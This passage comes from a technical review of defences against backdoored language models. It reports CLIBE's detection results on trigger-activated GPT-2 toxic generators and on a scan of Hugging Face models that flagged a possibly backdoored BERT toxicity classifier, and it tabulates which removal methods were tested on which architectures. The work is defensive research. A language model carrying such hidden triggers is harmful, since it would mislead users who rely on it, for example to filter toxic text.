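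Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on GPT-2 text generators that produce toxic text when a certain name or word appears. It detected 90% of the 40 backdoored models, with no false alarms. It needed a separate toxicity classifier to steer the search, so the defender has to guess what kind of harmful output to look for.

Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 language models from Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads a month, and CLIBE flagged three. Two scored about 1.9, just below the threshold for flagging, and rarely misclassified texts with test triggers. Both are probably false alarms, since an error rate of up to 10% would be expected to produce a few among 49 models. The third, a BERT model for detecting toxic language, scored 1.1. It misclassified 96% of the test texts to which a language model had added a continuation, a known type of trigger.

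That model had more than 190,000 downloads in one month in 2024. Zeng and colleagues reported it to Hugging Face and describe the backdoor as a hypothesis. A model can also handle machine-written text badly because its training data contained none, so the result doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The weakness is much the same either way for a user who relies on the model to filter toxic language.

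### Gaps in the tests

The table shows which models these studies covered. A dash means that none of them ran the test, though someone else may have.

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION, RAP, X-GRAAD | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Clean fine-tuning, MEFT, PURE | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Fine-pruning, NAD | yes | – | – | – |
| Head alignment (Jin and colleagues) | yes | – | – | – |
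| BTU | yes | two triggers | – | two triggers |
| Distillation into a new model | – | – | – | – |
| Screening of federated updates | yes | – | – | Medium only |
| CLIBE (detection only) | yes | yes | – | text generation only |

Removal methods have been tested least on GPT-2 classifiers. Only BTU has results for one, and it requires the original training data. PURE and X-GRAAD would need changes before they could be tested fairly on GPT-2. PURE examines attention from the first token, which in GPT-2 can attend only to itself. X-GRAAD adds up the attention each token receives, and the causal mask inflates that sum for early tokens.
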